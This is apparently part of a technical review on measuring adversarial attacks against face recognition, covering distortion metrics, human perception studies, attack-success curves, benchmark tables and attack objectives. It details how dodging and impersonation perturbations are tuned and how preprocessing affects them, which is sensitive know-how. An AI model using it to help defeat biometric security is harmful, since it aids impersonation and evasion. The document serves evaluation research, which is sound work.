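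Fréchet inception distance (FID) would probably stay low if every photograph in a collection were shifted by one pixel, because the average features would hardly change. Reassigning the photographs to different people would not raise it, because FID compares whole collections of images and does not depend on which person each image is assigned to.

An attack that slightly warps or realigns a face can score worse on PSNR and SSIM than one that covers it in visible grain. Researchers should check that the original and altered images line up before scoring them, because misalignment from software cropping or resizing also lowers the scores, even though the attacker didn't cause it.

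### Three tests with human observers from 2019

The most detailed comparisons of these metrics with human judgment date from 2019, and all used ordinary images, not faces. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether any pixel norm predicts when people notice a change. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 had used pixel norms to measure attacks, about half of them because earlier papers did.

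Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. Of the ten kinds of change tested on each photograph, eight altered chosen pixels by equal amounts and two followed the perturbations of the FGSM and PGD attacks.

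People noticed different kinds of change to a photograph at different values of the same norm, so the norm does not match perception.

| Photograph | Values changed | Median change per value when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Cat | 288 values in a central block of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | 30,603 values in a central square | 12 |
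| Panda | 30,603 values in a central square | 6 |
| Panda | All 268,203 values | 9.5 |

The first three rows change the same number of values, so by any pixel norm they should have the same threshold. But people noticed changes around the eyes at little more than half the strength they needed for scattered dots. If the cat result also holds for human faces, an attack concentrated on the eye region will be easier to see than a scattered one with the same norm. The panda results also conflict with the norms. People noticed a square with visible edges sooner than a weaker-looking change to the entire picture, although the square altered far fewer values.

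In the macaw results, people noticed the PGD noise at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, which is a PSNR of 42.0 dB for a picture of this size. When every value moved towards mid-grey by the same amount, they noticed the change only at about 4,402, or 29.5 dB. At a PSNR of 35 dB, people would therefore notice the PGD noise but not the shift towards mid-grey.

SSIM failed the same test, and so did the distance between features in the last hidden layer of a neural network. The experiment did not test LPIPS, which also compares network features but uses several layers and weights fitted to human judgments. The 3-norm, an unusual measure (the cube root of the summed cubed changes), did best but still varied considerably between kinds of change.

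Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, reached a more favourable result for PSNR and SSIM. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, producing 360 altered images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 observers saw each altered image next to its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues then fitted a curve between each metric and the average ratings and calculated the correlation.

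| Metric | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 norm | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD (most apparent distortion) is based on a model of human vision. Despite its faults, PSNR did better than SSIM. Fezza and colleagues concluded that norms are unsuitable for measuring perceived perturbations and that metrics such as PSNR should replace them. The data support this for L∞ but not for L2, because all the images had the same size, and at a fixed size PSNR is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale. The two therefore always put images in the same order, so their rank correlations are identical. The difference in the other column reflects how well the fitted curve suited each scale.

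The two studies are compatible. Fezza and colleagues compared computed noise that ranged from invisible to very annoying, and PSNR is good for distinguishing weak noise from strong. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant and varied the kind of change, and PSNR and the norms are unreliable for comparing different kinds of change. A PSNR comparison between two noise attacks on the same photographs therefore gives some information about visibility, but much less when noise is compared with a patch or a redrawn face.

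*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) replaced distortion metrics with a person's judgment. A program generated altered versions of an image, all of which fooled a classifier. A person picked the versions that looked closest to the original, and the program used those choices to produce new ones. The images were handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs of animals and vehicles.

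To check that the choices were not just personal taste, Salamati and colleagues showed 20 people 10 original images and asked them to pick the 5 closest to each from up to 20 altered images. An individual's picks differed from the group average by 0.73 choices, while picks based on the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) differed by 1.18. People therefore agreed with one another more than with the norm, but the gap was less than half a choice out of five, and the images were at most 40 by 40 pixels.

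### Observer studies since 2025

Newer studies in neighbouring fields do include faces. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to portraits so that image generators cannot learn a person's appearance from a few photographs. Volunteers tried to identify the altered pictures among images from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. They did no better than chance at an L∞ budget of 4, but many could detect the noise at a larger budget.

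A budget of 4 guarantees only that the PSNR is at least 36.1 dB, so the noise on these faces may have been stronger than the PGD noise that people noticed on the macaw at 42 dB. But the tasks differed, and Sen's participants watched the change grow and could return to the original image, which makes small differences easier to notice.

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tests attacks that stop software from putting one person's face on another's body. Each participant rated 100 pictures for visible artifacts on a scale from 1 to 5. There were 25 pictures from each of three attacks, plus 25 unaltered photographs to show how many artifacts people report when there are none. The AIR attack, which changes the illumination, was less noticeable than the other two. A lighting change can be large in every pixel and still look natural, so PSNR would probably be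 misleading here.

Neither study tests attacks on a biometric matcher or covers fingerprints, irises or signatures. Their results apply to dodging and impersonation attacks on faces only to the extent that the perturbations in those attacks look like the ones studied.

Work on other images shows how much test design matters. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that describe pictures, reports two tests. In one, people saw 25 altered and 25 clean images without the originals and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They flagged 42% of the altered images at an L∞ budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. These rates should be compared with the share of clean images that people flagged by mistake, which was higher at the smaller budget.

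In the other test, ten participants saw 40 images from four attacks, all at a budget of 16, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and only about 30% from each of the remaining two. The attacks therefore differed widely in visibility even though they had the same budget. Because all 40 images were altered and participants had to select half, the percentages rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often a person would notice one in daily life.

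*SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a more careful procedure for attacks that have no norm limit. Each participant sees 106 images, a mix of real photographs, attack images and six attention checks, and rates on a graded scale how strongly each one has been modified. The scale records more detail than a yes-or-no answer, and the real photographs again provide a baseline. *SCOOTER* uses ordinary photographs, but the same design would work for faces.

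### Does invisibility matter if nobody looks?

All of this assumes that a person might see the altered image. Sen and colleagues call this person the inspector, who removes suspicious items before they reach the classifier. Many face recognition systems have no inspector, including those that unlock phones and many office doors.

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that researchers have overrated imperceptibility, because no one is near an unattended camera to notice an attack. Their own attack, AdvColor, presents a printed photograph of the target under coloured light, which anyone nearby would notice.

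In a survey, 40 people who work in the industry saw examples of several kinds of attack. Afterward, 78% considered attacks without a norm limit more harmful in practice than norm-limited attacks, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. Respondents rated norm-limited attacks as the least visible and the least harmful. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

The survey is modest evidence. Cao and colleagues recruited anonymous respondents through an online work platform, showed them examples that included AdvColor and a description of its performance, and collected opinions rather than incident counts. More than half of the respondents, including all the managers, also said that companies should not underestimate norm-limited attacks. The central point, that a low PSNR raises no human suspicion when nobody sees the image, doesn't depend on the survey.

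Distortion can also make an attack fail a system's automatic checks. The system that Cao and colleagues tested in the same paper checks whether the face is live and whether the image is good enough before it compares identities. When they gave four older attacks the same generous pixel limits as AdvColor, those attacks often fooled the liveness check but damaged the faces so much that they failed later stages. The best of them got through the whole system in 47% of cases, against 72% for the comparable version of AdvColor. Fingerprint systems also score image quality. But an automatic quality check depends on what its designers trained it on, so it may not flag the same distortions as PSNR or a human viewer.

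The reply to Cao and colleagues is that people do look at many biometric images at some point. A clerk may look at the photograph in a passport application, an auditor may review enrolled images years later, and an officer at an attended border gate can see a traveller who wears odd glasses or stands in purple light. An attack that works at an unattended office door could fail in all of these situations. People who use dodging tools for privacy also inspect their own pictures.

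These people also look for different things. The officer at the gate sees the traveller but may never see the digital image, so they would miss pixel noise added after capture, however strong. The clerk has the applicant's photograph but not the unaltered version, so they would miss a faint change in skin tone but might notice ghosting around the eyes. Only the privacy user can compare the two versions side by side, as the observers in Fezza and colleagues' study did. For the clerk and the auditor, a fairer test is to show altered and unaltered photographs without the originals and count false alarms as well as detections.

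## Measuring attack success at a given level of distortion

Many attack papers report one success rate and one distortion figure, for instance an ASR of 80% at a mean PSNR of 36 dB. Most attacks succeed more often when they are allowed to change the image more, so these two numbers describe a single point on a curve. Readers can't tell from them whether the attack would still work with half the change, or whether another attack reaches 90% at 33 dB because it is stronger or only because it changes the image more.

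*Imperceptible Face Forgery Attack via Adversarial Semantic Mask* (2024) shows why success should be measured at more than one perturbation size. The study attacks software that detects forged faces, not a matcher, at six sizes from 0 to 0.25. Success rises with size, while PSNR and SSIM get worse. Above 0.15, success hardly improves but image quality falls quickly, so the researchers chose 0.15. If they had tested only 0.25, they would have reported a similar success rate with far more damage to the image.

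### A curve from ten pairs of photographs

To draw the whole curve, an evaluator finds the smallest perturbation that succeeds for each pair of photographs. If the attack takes a budget, the evaluator runs it repeatedly with different budgets. Suppose it fails at budgets of 1 and 2 and succeeds at 3. The evaluator next tries 2.5, halfway between the largest failure and the smallest success. If 2.5 works, the next trial is 2.25, and each further trial halves the remaining interval. Ten halvings narrow an interval of 1 to about 0.001. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used this binary search on image classifiers, and the RobFR benchmark applied it to faces a year later.

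The evaluator can then calculate the success rate at any budget without running another attack. With *d* for the smallest successful perturbation of a pair,

ASR(ε) = (number of pairs with *d* ≤ ε) ÷ (total number of pairs)

A curve built this way never falls as the budget grows. A one-step attack such as FGSM can overshoot, succeeding at a budget of 2 and failing at 3, but the success at 2 also counts at 3 because an attacker allowed to change pixels by up to 3 can choose to change them by 2.

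Here are invented minimum perturbations for two attacks on the same ten pairs, as L∞ norms on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| Attack B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Counting the entries at or below each budget gives the two curves. The last column uses whichever attack needed less change on each pair.

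| Budget ε | ASR of A | ASR of B | Better attack for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curves cross between ε = 3 and ε = 4, so attack A would appear stronger than B in a paper with tests only at ε = 2, but weaker in one with tests only at ε = 4.

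A curve can be summarised by its median minimum perturbation, the budget at which half the attempts succeed. The median is 2.1 for A and 2.75 for B, so A looks stronger. The mean reverses the order, at 3.78 for A and 2.72 for B, because two difficult pairs raise A's mean. The mean also equals the area between the curve and the 100% line, which is why some benchmarks rank attacks by area. A needs less change than B on most faces but far more on a few, and this difference can't be summarised in a single number.

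### RobFR: fifteen face matchers and nine defences

The 2020 RobFR benchmark is still the largest set of such measurements for faces. Yang and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection with 3,000 pairs of images showing the same person and 3,000 showing two different people. They tested dodging on the same-person pairs and impersonation on the different-person pairs. For each matcher, they set the threshold that gave the best accuracy on LFW. All attacks in this part of the benchmark were white-box and worked on aligned crops.

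Besides FGSM and C&W, the benchmark used the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps, and MIM, which adds momentum so that each step partly continues the previous one. The table gives medians on the 0-to-255 scale, measured as RMSE for C&W and as the largest change to any pixel value for BIM. The suffix "IR" marks five matchers with the same network design but different training objectives.

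| Matcher | C&W, dodging | C&W, impersonation | BIM, dodging | BIM, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.54 | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| MobileNet | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
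| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| ResNet50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Softmax-IR | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| SphereFace-IR | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| AM-IR | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace-IR | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ArcFace-IR | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.72 | 1.25 |

All fifteen C&W curves pass 50% success before the RMSE reaches one brightness level, with median PSNRs from 49.5 to 56.3 dB. The BIM curves pass 50% before the largest pixel change reaches 2 levels. The popular budget of 8 is therefore far above the range where success rises steeply, so almost every white-box attempt succeeds and matchers are hard to tell apart.

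A matcher's accuracy did not predict its resistance to attack. Yang and colleagues concluded that network design matters more than the training objective, and that larger networks resist better. Eight of the matchers share one training objective, so their networks can be compared fairly cleanly. Among these, the two largest networks (ResNet50 and CosFace-IR) have C&W dodging medians of 0.79 and 0.85, against 0.59 to 0.71 for the five light ones. But larger networks are not always more resistant. The mid-sized CosFace, at 0.65, falls within the range of the light ones, and FaceNet, with 28 million parameters, is easier to dodge than MobileFace, which has 1.2 million.

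Impersonation took less change than dodging on fourteen of the fifteen matchers, although it is usually harder in tests without access to the matcher. One likely reason is that photographs of different people usually score near 0, so an attack only has to raise the score a little to reach a threshold of 0.2. FaceNet, the exception, has the second-highest threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.42. But impersonation also took less change on AM-IR, which has the highest threshold, 0.46, so the way each matcher spreads its scores must matter too.

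Yang and colleagues then tested nine defended models. Three transform the image before it reaches the network, using JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction (coarser pixel values), or random resizing and padding. The other six use adversarial training, which adds attacked images, here with an L∞ budget of 8, to the training data.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | C&W, dodging | BIM, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|
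| None (range of 15 matchers) | 98.2–99.7% | 0.54–0.85 | 1.06–1.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 0.75 | 2.77 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 1.86 | 4.56 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3% | 2.06 | 10.34 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 2.38 | 10.59 |
| SphereFace-AT | 88.9% | 1.43 | 9.88 |
| AM-AT | 85.0% | 2.00 | 9.88 |
| CosFace-AT | 86.2% | 1.96 | 9.83 |
| ArcFace-AT | 87.7% | 1.86 | 9.89 |

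Adversarial training raises the median perturbation BIM needs to around 10, several times the range for undefended matchers. The gain is much smaller against C&W, with half the dodging attempts against PGD-AT succeeding at an RMSE of about 2 (a PSNR of 42 dB). The training used L∞ perturbations and protects best against those. It also reduces accuracy, and PGD-AT misjudges about one pair in eleven without any attack. JPEG compression raises the BIM median but leaves the C&W median within the range for undefended matchers.

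RobFR reports the success rate of black-box attacks at a fixed perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues used four open matchers to prepare adversarial images, then submitted them to Microsoft's commercial service as it stood in 2020. The attacks succeeded in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Without results at other budgets, we can't tell how much smaller the changes could have been.

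### What later benchmarks added

A minimum perturbation is only the smallest one that a particular attack found, and a better attack might find a smaller one. In RobFR's tests of dodging attacks on ArcFace, the median RMSE was 0.89 with MIM, 0.83 with BIM and 0.79 with C&W on the same photographs. The lowest figure is the most useful measure of ArcFace's robustness, but it is still only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs.

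Computing time also affects the ranking. RobFR ran BIM and MIM for 20 steps and C&W for 100, so part of C&W's lead may come from the extra steps. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage for attacks on image classifiers by capping the number of forward and backward passes through the network. They compared 102 implementations and found that different versions of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors in some attacks' code. Many implementations returned the last image they computed, so AttackBench keeps the best one instead.

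Cinà and colleagues estimate the smallest possible change to each image by taking the smallest perturbation that any attack found, as in the last column of the invented example, but for the whole collection. These minimums form a combined curve, and each attack scores between 0 and 1 according to how closely its own curve follows it. The combined curve is still empirical, so a new attack can change it.

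Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, applied the same idea to defences and measured how often curves cross. They varied the budget around the value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places under the L2 norm. On the larger ImageNet photographs, all ten models moved at least two places under L∞. They propose ranking defences by area over the whole range of budgets. This removes the arbitrary choice of ε but gives weight to budgets at which anyone would notice the damage, so the left end of the curve is still the relevant part for invisible changes.

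Neither study covers biometric matchers. Newer work on faces has extended the budget to changes other than pixel noise. BoundStyle, an attack from *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), edits a face through an image generator, for example by altering age or expression. Its budget caps the L2 norm of the change made to the generator's internal code. An evaluator can plot dodging success against that budget, but a given budget doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of pixel change, so PSNR has to be computed from the finished images.

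Shapira and colleagues tested seven matchers with 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. A 50% success rate measured on 216 pairs has a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for RobFR's 3,000 pairs. Small gaps between curves based on a few hundred pairs may therefore be due to chance.

### Comparisons that mislead

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) examines face matchers hardened against attack, including RobFR's adversarially trained ones. It notes that an attack based on ZOO, which estimates the effect of each pixel from the matcher's scores, succeeded only with perturbations whose average L2 norm was as high as 9. On a 112-by-112 crop with pixels from 0 to 1, a norm of 9 corresponds to a PSNR of 26.7 dB. C&W, which had full access to the matcher, needed changes with a PSNR of about 42 dB to succeed in half of its dodging attempts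 against PGD-AT. A table listing only success rates would not show this difference of about 15 dB.

Averaging perturbation size over successes only can make an attack look gentler just because its budget was smaller. Suppose the invented attack A succeeds on five of ten pairs with a budget of 2, and their mean perturbation is 1.34. With a budget of 16, it succeeds on all ten, and the mean rises to 3.78. The second mean is almost three times the first, even though the perturbations on the five pairs that both runs solved are identical. The first mean is lower only because it leaves out the five harder pairs.

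This error makes weak attacks look better than they are, because an attack that succeeds only on easy faces will show little distortion. An evaluator can avoid it by comparing two attacks only on the pairs where both succeeded. The evaluator can also treat the distortion of every failed attempt as larger than that of any successful one and take the median over all pairs, which works as long as more than half the attempts succeed.

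Taken literally, RobFR's formula counts an attack as successful whenever the matcher's final decision is wrong, even if the matcher misjudged that pair without any attack. This makes little difference for ArcFace, which is 99.5% accurate. For AM-AT, which is 85.0% accurate, the average success rate over both attack goals would be 15% at a budget of zero. When Dong and colleagues measured untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, they counted only images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, so the success rate is zero at a budget of zero.

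Studies measure attack success at different false accept rates (FARs). Deb and colleagues tested at a FAR of 0.1%, Shapira and colleagues at a limit such as 1%, and some studies allow higher rates. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku, set the threshold where false accepts and false rejects were about equally common, which gave a FAR of 8.3%. Mahmoudifar attacked 200 same-person and 200 different-person pairs that the matcher had judged correctly, and measured PGD at five perturbation budgets.

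| Budget (−1 to 1 scale) | Same budget (0–255 scale) | Minimum PSNR | Dodging ASR | Impersonation ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.26 | 60.0 dB | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.004 | 0.51 | 54.0 dB | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.006 | 0.77 | 50.5 dB | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.008 | 1.02 | 48.0 dB | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.010 | 1.28 | 46.0 dB | 49.5% | 82.5% |

RobFR's FaceNet uses a related network, so the two can be roughly compared. The dodging curve in the thesis reaches 50% just above a change of 1.28, close to RobFR's BIM median of 1.17. The impersonation curve reaches 50% at about 0.7, roughly half of RobFR's 1.31. The training and photographs differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the threshold. FaceNet's 99.2% accuracy on LFW means that its FAR there was at most 1.6%.

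Mahmoudifar's average scores show that the lenient threshold makes impersonation easier than dodging. Pairs of unaltered photographs scored −0.01 on average for different people and 0.61 for the same person, and the threshold was 0.227. On average, an impersonation had to raise the score by 0.24 and a dodge had to lower it by 0.38. A stricter threshold would move the impersonation curve to the right and the dodging curve to the left. Two papers that use FARs of 1% and 0.1% can therefore report different success rates for the same attack, even if they test the same images on the same matcher.

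### What happens between the photograph and the matcher

RobFR and the Turku thesis both attack aligned crops, so the perturbation reaches the network almost unchanged. An altered photograph submitted to a complete system first goes through face detection, cropping, resizing and often compression.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated the effect of face detection and resizing. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three dodging attacks. They used the ArcFace matcher from RobFR both to prepare and to test the images, so only the preprocessing changed. They tried seven face detectors and four interpolation methods, which calculate the new pixel values when an image is resized. The table shows success rates at a budget of 8 for LowKey, an attack designed to protect photographs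 on social media.

| Detector used to prepare the attack | System uses the same detector | System uses RetinaFace | System uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| OpenCV | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Dlib | 100% | 48% | 23% |
| MediaPipe | 100% | 54% | 22% |
| Centerface | 100% | 53% | 22% |

Each row uses the same image files, so the distortion within it is constant. Attack success still falls from 100% to as little as 22% when a different program draws the box around the face. MTCNN and RetinaFace draw similar boxes, and images prepared for one work on the other. The effect also depends on which program prepared the images and which one the attacked system uses. Images prepared with OpenCV dodged the RetinaFace system in 92% of cases, compared with 48% for those prepared with Dlib.

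These rates probably understate how much the attacks were weakened. A budget of 8 is about five times the BIM median for dodging ArcFace in RobFR, so an attack can lose much of its effect on the score before its success rate falls. The FAR was 5%, which makes dodging harder than it would be at 0.1%. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, so scores don't translate directly into success. Images prepared with MTCNN scored higher against their originals in the Dlib system than in the OpenCV system (0.56 against 0.39) but evaded the Dlib system more often, in 96% of cases.

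Even with the same detector, the attack changes the detected face box. Croft and colleagues reused the box from the unaltered photograph in their main tests. When they ran detection again on the altered photograph, the new box overlapped the old one by about 93%, and LowKey's average score against the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30. That is still far too low for a match, but an attack limited to smaller perturbations would have a smaller margin.

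Croft and colleagues found that the choice of interpolation method made almost no difference, while Parlayıcı and colleagues traced most of the loss in their pipeline test to resampling. Croft and colleagues computed the attack through the whole chain of detection and resizing, then swapped one interpolation method for another. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed it on a shrunken version of the entire photograph, then put the result through a chain that placed the pixels on a new grid. Apparently, changing the way of averaging neighbouring pixels weakens an attack much less than changing the alignment of the grid. Neither change explains why MIM failed almost completely when Croft and colleagues prepared it with nearest-neighbour interpolation, even against a system using the same method. That failure suggests a fault in the run.

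Their reported average PSNR of 12.5 dB is also unusable, because budgets of 8 and 12 guarantee at least 30.1 and 26.5 dB, respectively. A PSNR of 12.5 dB would mean a typical change of 60 brightness levels. Confusing the 0 to 1 and −1 to 1 pixel scales would explain only 6 dB of the gap.

Compression and filtering remove part of the perturbation. Mahmoudifar applied four common filters to images that FGSM and PGD had altered with the largest perturbation budget, 0.010.

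| Filter | Unaltered pairs judged correctly | FGSM ASR | PGD ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55.8% | 66.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.5% | 33.0% | 40.3% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 99.0% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Colour depth of 4 bits | 99.0% | 40.8% | 47.3% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 99.8% | 40.5% | 49.0% |

JPEG compression lowered PGD's success rate by about 26 percentage points and barely reduced accuracy. But the largest change in these images was 1.28 brightness levels, and JPEG compression normally starts from 8-bit pixels, so rounding to whole levels may account for part of the drop. At a budget of about one level, PGD's unfiltered success rate was 55.5%, which suggests that rounding could explain about ten of the 26 points. Testing the attack images after saving them as uncompressed 8-bit files would show how much rounding contributes. At the smallest budget in the thesis,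 a quarter of a level, rounding would probably erase the perturbation completely.

Mahmoudifar's attacks also did not account for the filters. Dong and colleagues warn that an attack designed with such a transformation in mind can get around it, and Mahmoudifar likewise treats the results as a first check and not a guarantee. The figures apply only to attack images that were not designed to survive the system's compression or smoothing.

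Filters can also show what an attack's success depends on. DiffPrivate alters faces with an image generator and appears to work through visible changes to the face. Shapira and colleagues found that JPEG compression and similar filters sharply reduced its success, although these filters leave visible features largely intact. From this result and an analysis of the images' fine detail, they concluded that DiffPrivate also adds pixel noise too faint to see. PSNR computed on its output would mostly reflect the visible changes, while much of the attack's success may come from noise that hardly affects PSNR.

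## How a distance penalty in the attack objective changes the balance

How an attack balances success against distortion depends largely on its objective, the quantity that the attack software is set to maximise. The simplest objective is how far the score moves in the attacker's direction. This does not penalise large changes, so the attacker needs a budget to limit their size. A distance penalty subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the change, so a larger change raises the objective only if it moves the score enough to outweigh the added penalty.

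Attack papers use four main designs, which differ in what the attacker fixes in advance.

| Design | Example | What the attacker fixes | What varies from image to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard budget | FGSM, PGD | The largest allowed change | The final score, and so success |
| Fixed penalty weight | A weighted sum of score and distance | The price of a change, in units of score | Both the size of the change and success |
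| Weight searched for each image | C&W | Success | The size of the change |
| Penalty that is flat below a chosen size | AdvBiom | The size that costs nothing extra, and the price above it | Both the size of the change and success |

In a budgeted attack, the attacker mostly chooses the distortion and the success rate is the result, whereas in C&W the distortion is the result and the success rate is mostly chosen. A report on an attack with a fixed penalty weight needs to include both figures, because changing the weight changes both.

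### Hard budgets: FGSM and PGD

FGSM starts from the gradient of the objective, which lists how quickly the objective rises as each pixel value increases. It keeps only the signs and takes a single step:

altered image = original + ε · sign(gradient)

PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step makes the perturbation exceed the budget, PGD projects the perturbation back to the nearest point within it. With an L∞ budget, it clips each pixel change to between −ε and ε. With an L2 budget, it scales down the whole perturbation. For example, it multiplies a perturbation of norm 2.5 by 0.8 to meet a budget of 2.

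FGSM and PGD come from image classification, where the objective is the classifier's error over a fixed list of classes. A face matcher has no such list, because it must compare people who were not in its training data. Deb and colleagues therefore replaced the classification error with 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered photographs. Raising this value pushes the embeddings apart. In their example images, FGSM lowered the ArcFace score to 0.27, and PGD lowered it to 0.12 with more visible changes.

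Under this objective, the gradient is zero at the unaltered photograph, because a photograph scores exactly 1 against itself, the highest possible score. This gives the attack no direction to start in, so it has to begin from a slightly randomised copy or use another photograph of the same person for comparison.

PGD does not penalize larger changes as long as they stay within the budget. If a change of 2 would be enough and the budget is 8, PGD will usually use much more than 2 unless the software stops as soon as the attack succeeds.

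### A fixed penalty weight in a linear model

The effect of a penalty weight is easiest to see if the score responds to the pixels in a straight line. Write g for the gradient of the score and δ for the perturbation. The score gain is then g·δ, the sum over all pixel values of gradient times change. With a penalty on the squared L2 norm, the attacker maximises

g·δ − λ‖δ‖²

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every pixel change is zero, so g − 2λδ = 0 and

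δ = g ÷ (2λ)

The norm of the perturbation is ‖g‖ ÷ (2λ), and the score gain is ‖g‖² ÷ (2λ). Doubling λ halves both, along with the RMSE, so PSNR rises by 6.02 dB.

Suppose the score must rise by Δ to reach the threshold. For a given norm, the score rises most when δ points in the same direction as g, and the increase is then ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖. A successful perturbation therefore needs a norm of at least Δ ÷ ‖g‖. The penalised attack reaches this minimum when λ = ‖g‖² ÷ (2Δ). With a larger λ the attack fails, and with a smaller λ it succeeds but changes the image more than necessary.

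Two invented impersonation attempts, on pairs A and B, each need a score gain of 0.30. The crops have 112 × 112 × 3 values, with pixels from 0 to 1. The gradient norm is 0.3 for pair A and 0.2 for pair B, so the smallest successful perturbations have norms of 1.0 (a PSNR of 45.8 dB) for A and 1.5 (42.2 dB) for B.

| λ | PSNR, pair A | Score gain, pair A | PSNR, pair B | Score gain, pair B | Successful attacks |
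|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36.2 dB | 0.90 | 39.7 dB | 0.40 | A and B |
| 0.10 | 42.2 dB | 0.45 | 45.8 dB | 0.20 | A only |
| 0.20 | 48.3 dB | 0.23 | 51.8 dB | 0.10 | None |

At every penalty weight, the attack changes pair A more than pair B, although pair A needs less change. This happens because the penalty for a given amount of change is the same on both pairs, but each unit of change raises the score more on pair A. An attack with a hard L2 budget of 1.5 would succeed on both pairs at 42.2 dB. For a single image, every penalty weight λ matches a budget of ‖g‖ ÷ (2λ), but over a collection of images the two designs distribute the distortion differently.

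FGSM also follows from the linear model. Under an L∞ budget, each pixel value contributes to the gain separately, so the best choice is to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient.

This derivation depends on the squared norm. Some attacks penalise the plain norm instead, so the objective is g·δ − λ‖δ‖. For a perturbation of norm r along g, this equals r · (‖g‖ − λ). If λ is below ‖g‖, the perturbation grows until something else limits it, and if λ is above ‖g‖, the best perturbation is zero. When λ is close to ‖g‖, a small change in λ can therefore determine whether the attack perturbs the image.

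The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the distance it multiplies, so researchers can't compare weights across papers without the formula. On a crop with 37,632 values, a weight of 1 on the mean squared error is the same as a weight of about 0.000027 on the squared L2 norm. Switching pixels from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies the squared norm by 65,025.

### Where real matchers depart from the line

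A cosine score can't exceed 1, but the linear model can predict a higher one. At the lowest weight in the table, pair A gains 0.90, so if its starting score were 0.2, the model would predict 1.10. In a real matcher, the gain per unit of change usually shrinks as the altered face's embedding approaches the target's, so halving λ less than doubles the perturbation and PSNR falls by less than 6 dB.

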